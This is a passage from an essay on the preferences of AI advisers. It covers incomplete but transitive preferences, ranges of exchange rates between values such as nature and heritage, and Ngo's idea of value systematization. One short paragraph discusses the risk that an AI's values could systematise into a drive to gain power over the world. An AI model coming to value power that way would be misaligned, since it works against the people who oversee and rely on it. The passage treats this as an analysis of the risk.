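Keeping transitivity without completeness is technically easy. Suppose the model prefers one option to another only if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. These preferences are transitive because if X is at least as good as Y on every value, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Suppose also that saving the giant panda scores 9 for nature and 2 for heritage, while saving the pyramids scores 2 for nature and 9 for heritage. Neither option is at least as good on both values, so the model has no preference. It still has none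 if the pyramids' heritage score rises to 10, so by the small improvement test this is a gap in its preferences rather than indifference.

The difficulty is that gaps multiply. If two options' scores on each value are independent and random, the chance that one of them wins on all of k values is

2 × (1/2)^k

A model that refused every trade-off between its values could rank half of all pairs of options if it had two values, about 6 per cent if it had five, and about 0.2 per cent if it had ten. With many values, it would have almost no preferences and would be useless as an adviser.

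It could do better by accepting a range of exchange rates. Suppose it counts a point of nature as worth between half a point and two points of heritage, and prefers one option to another only if that option scores higher at every rate. Saving a minor temple scores 2 for nature and 3 for heritage. The strict rule can't rank the temple against the panda, because the temple is slightly better for heritage. With the range, the panda scores higher at every rate, with 6.5 against 4 at the lowest and 20 against 7 at the highest. The panda and the pyramids remain unranked, since the pyramids score higher at the lowest rate (10 against 6.5) and the panda at the highest (20 against 13). The preferences are still transitive, and options now go unranked only where the comparison is hard.

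This is close to how many thoughtful people seem to treat such questions, though forced-choice experiments would miss it.

### Could reflection turn many values into one?

Reflection might also push a model the other way, towards fewer values and fewer gaps. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes a process in which an agent comes to treat its existing values as special cases of something simpler and broader. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else but end up caring mainly about maximising welfare. They use that goal to explain many of their intuitions and reject the rest. Someone who valued honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty is only a means, and start lying whenever it is useful.

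Ngo thinks AI values could become coherent in this way, with dangerous results. A system that at first valued curiosity, access to more tools and stored resources might come to value gaining power over the world.

A commenter asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z would come to value W, a simple rule that generates all three, when it could use W as a shortcut and go on caring about X, Y and Z. Ngo replied that unsystematic values are often undefined where they conflict, and that a capable mind will notice that its thinking doesn't make sense there and try to correct it. For example, someone with a rule against lying and a rule against causing harm has no procedure for cases where only a lie prevents harm. Another commenter suggested a more modest correction, adding an exception that specifies which rule takes priority in such cases.

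The norm of coherence doesn't determine which of these corrections to make. A list of 500 outcomes with a number beside each is coherent, however arbitrary the numbers, and so is a set of rules with a thousand exceptions, provided that the rankings it produces are never circular. Systematisation comes from a preference for simplicity, which Ngo contrasts with conservatism, the preference for keeping the values one already has. Fully accepting transitivity therefore need not push a model towards utilitarianism.

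A reflective model would then keep more or less of its present values depending on how it balanced simplicity against conservatism. Ngo points out that people feel a strong urge to systematise their morals but almost none to systematise their taste in food. He expects early human-level AI systems to be more conservative than people, because they have less need to save on memory and data. If he is right, such a system could leave the panda and the pyramids unranked and not consider that a mistake.
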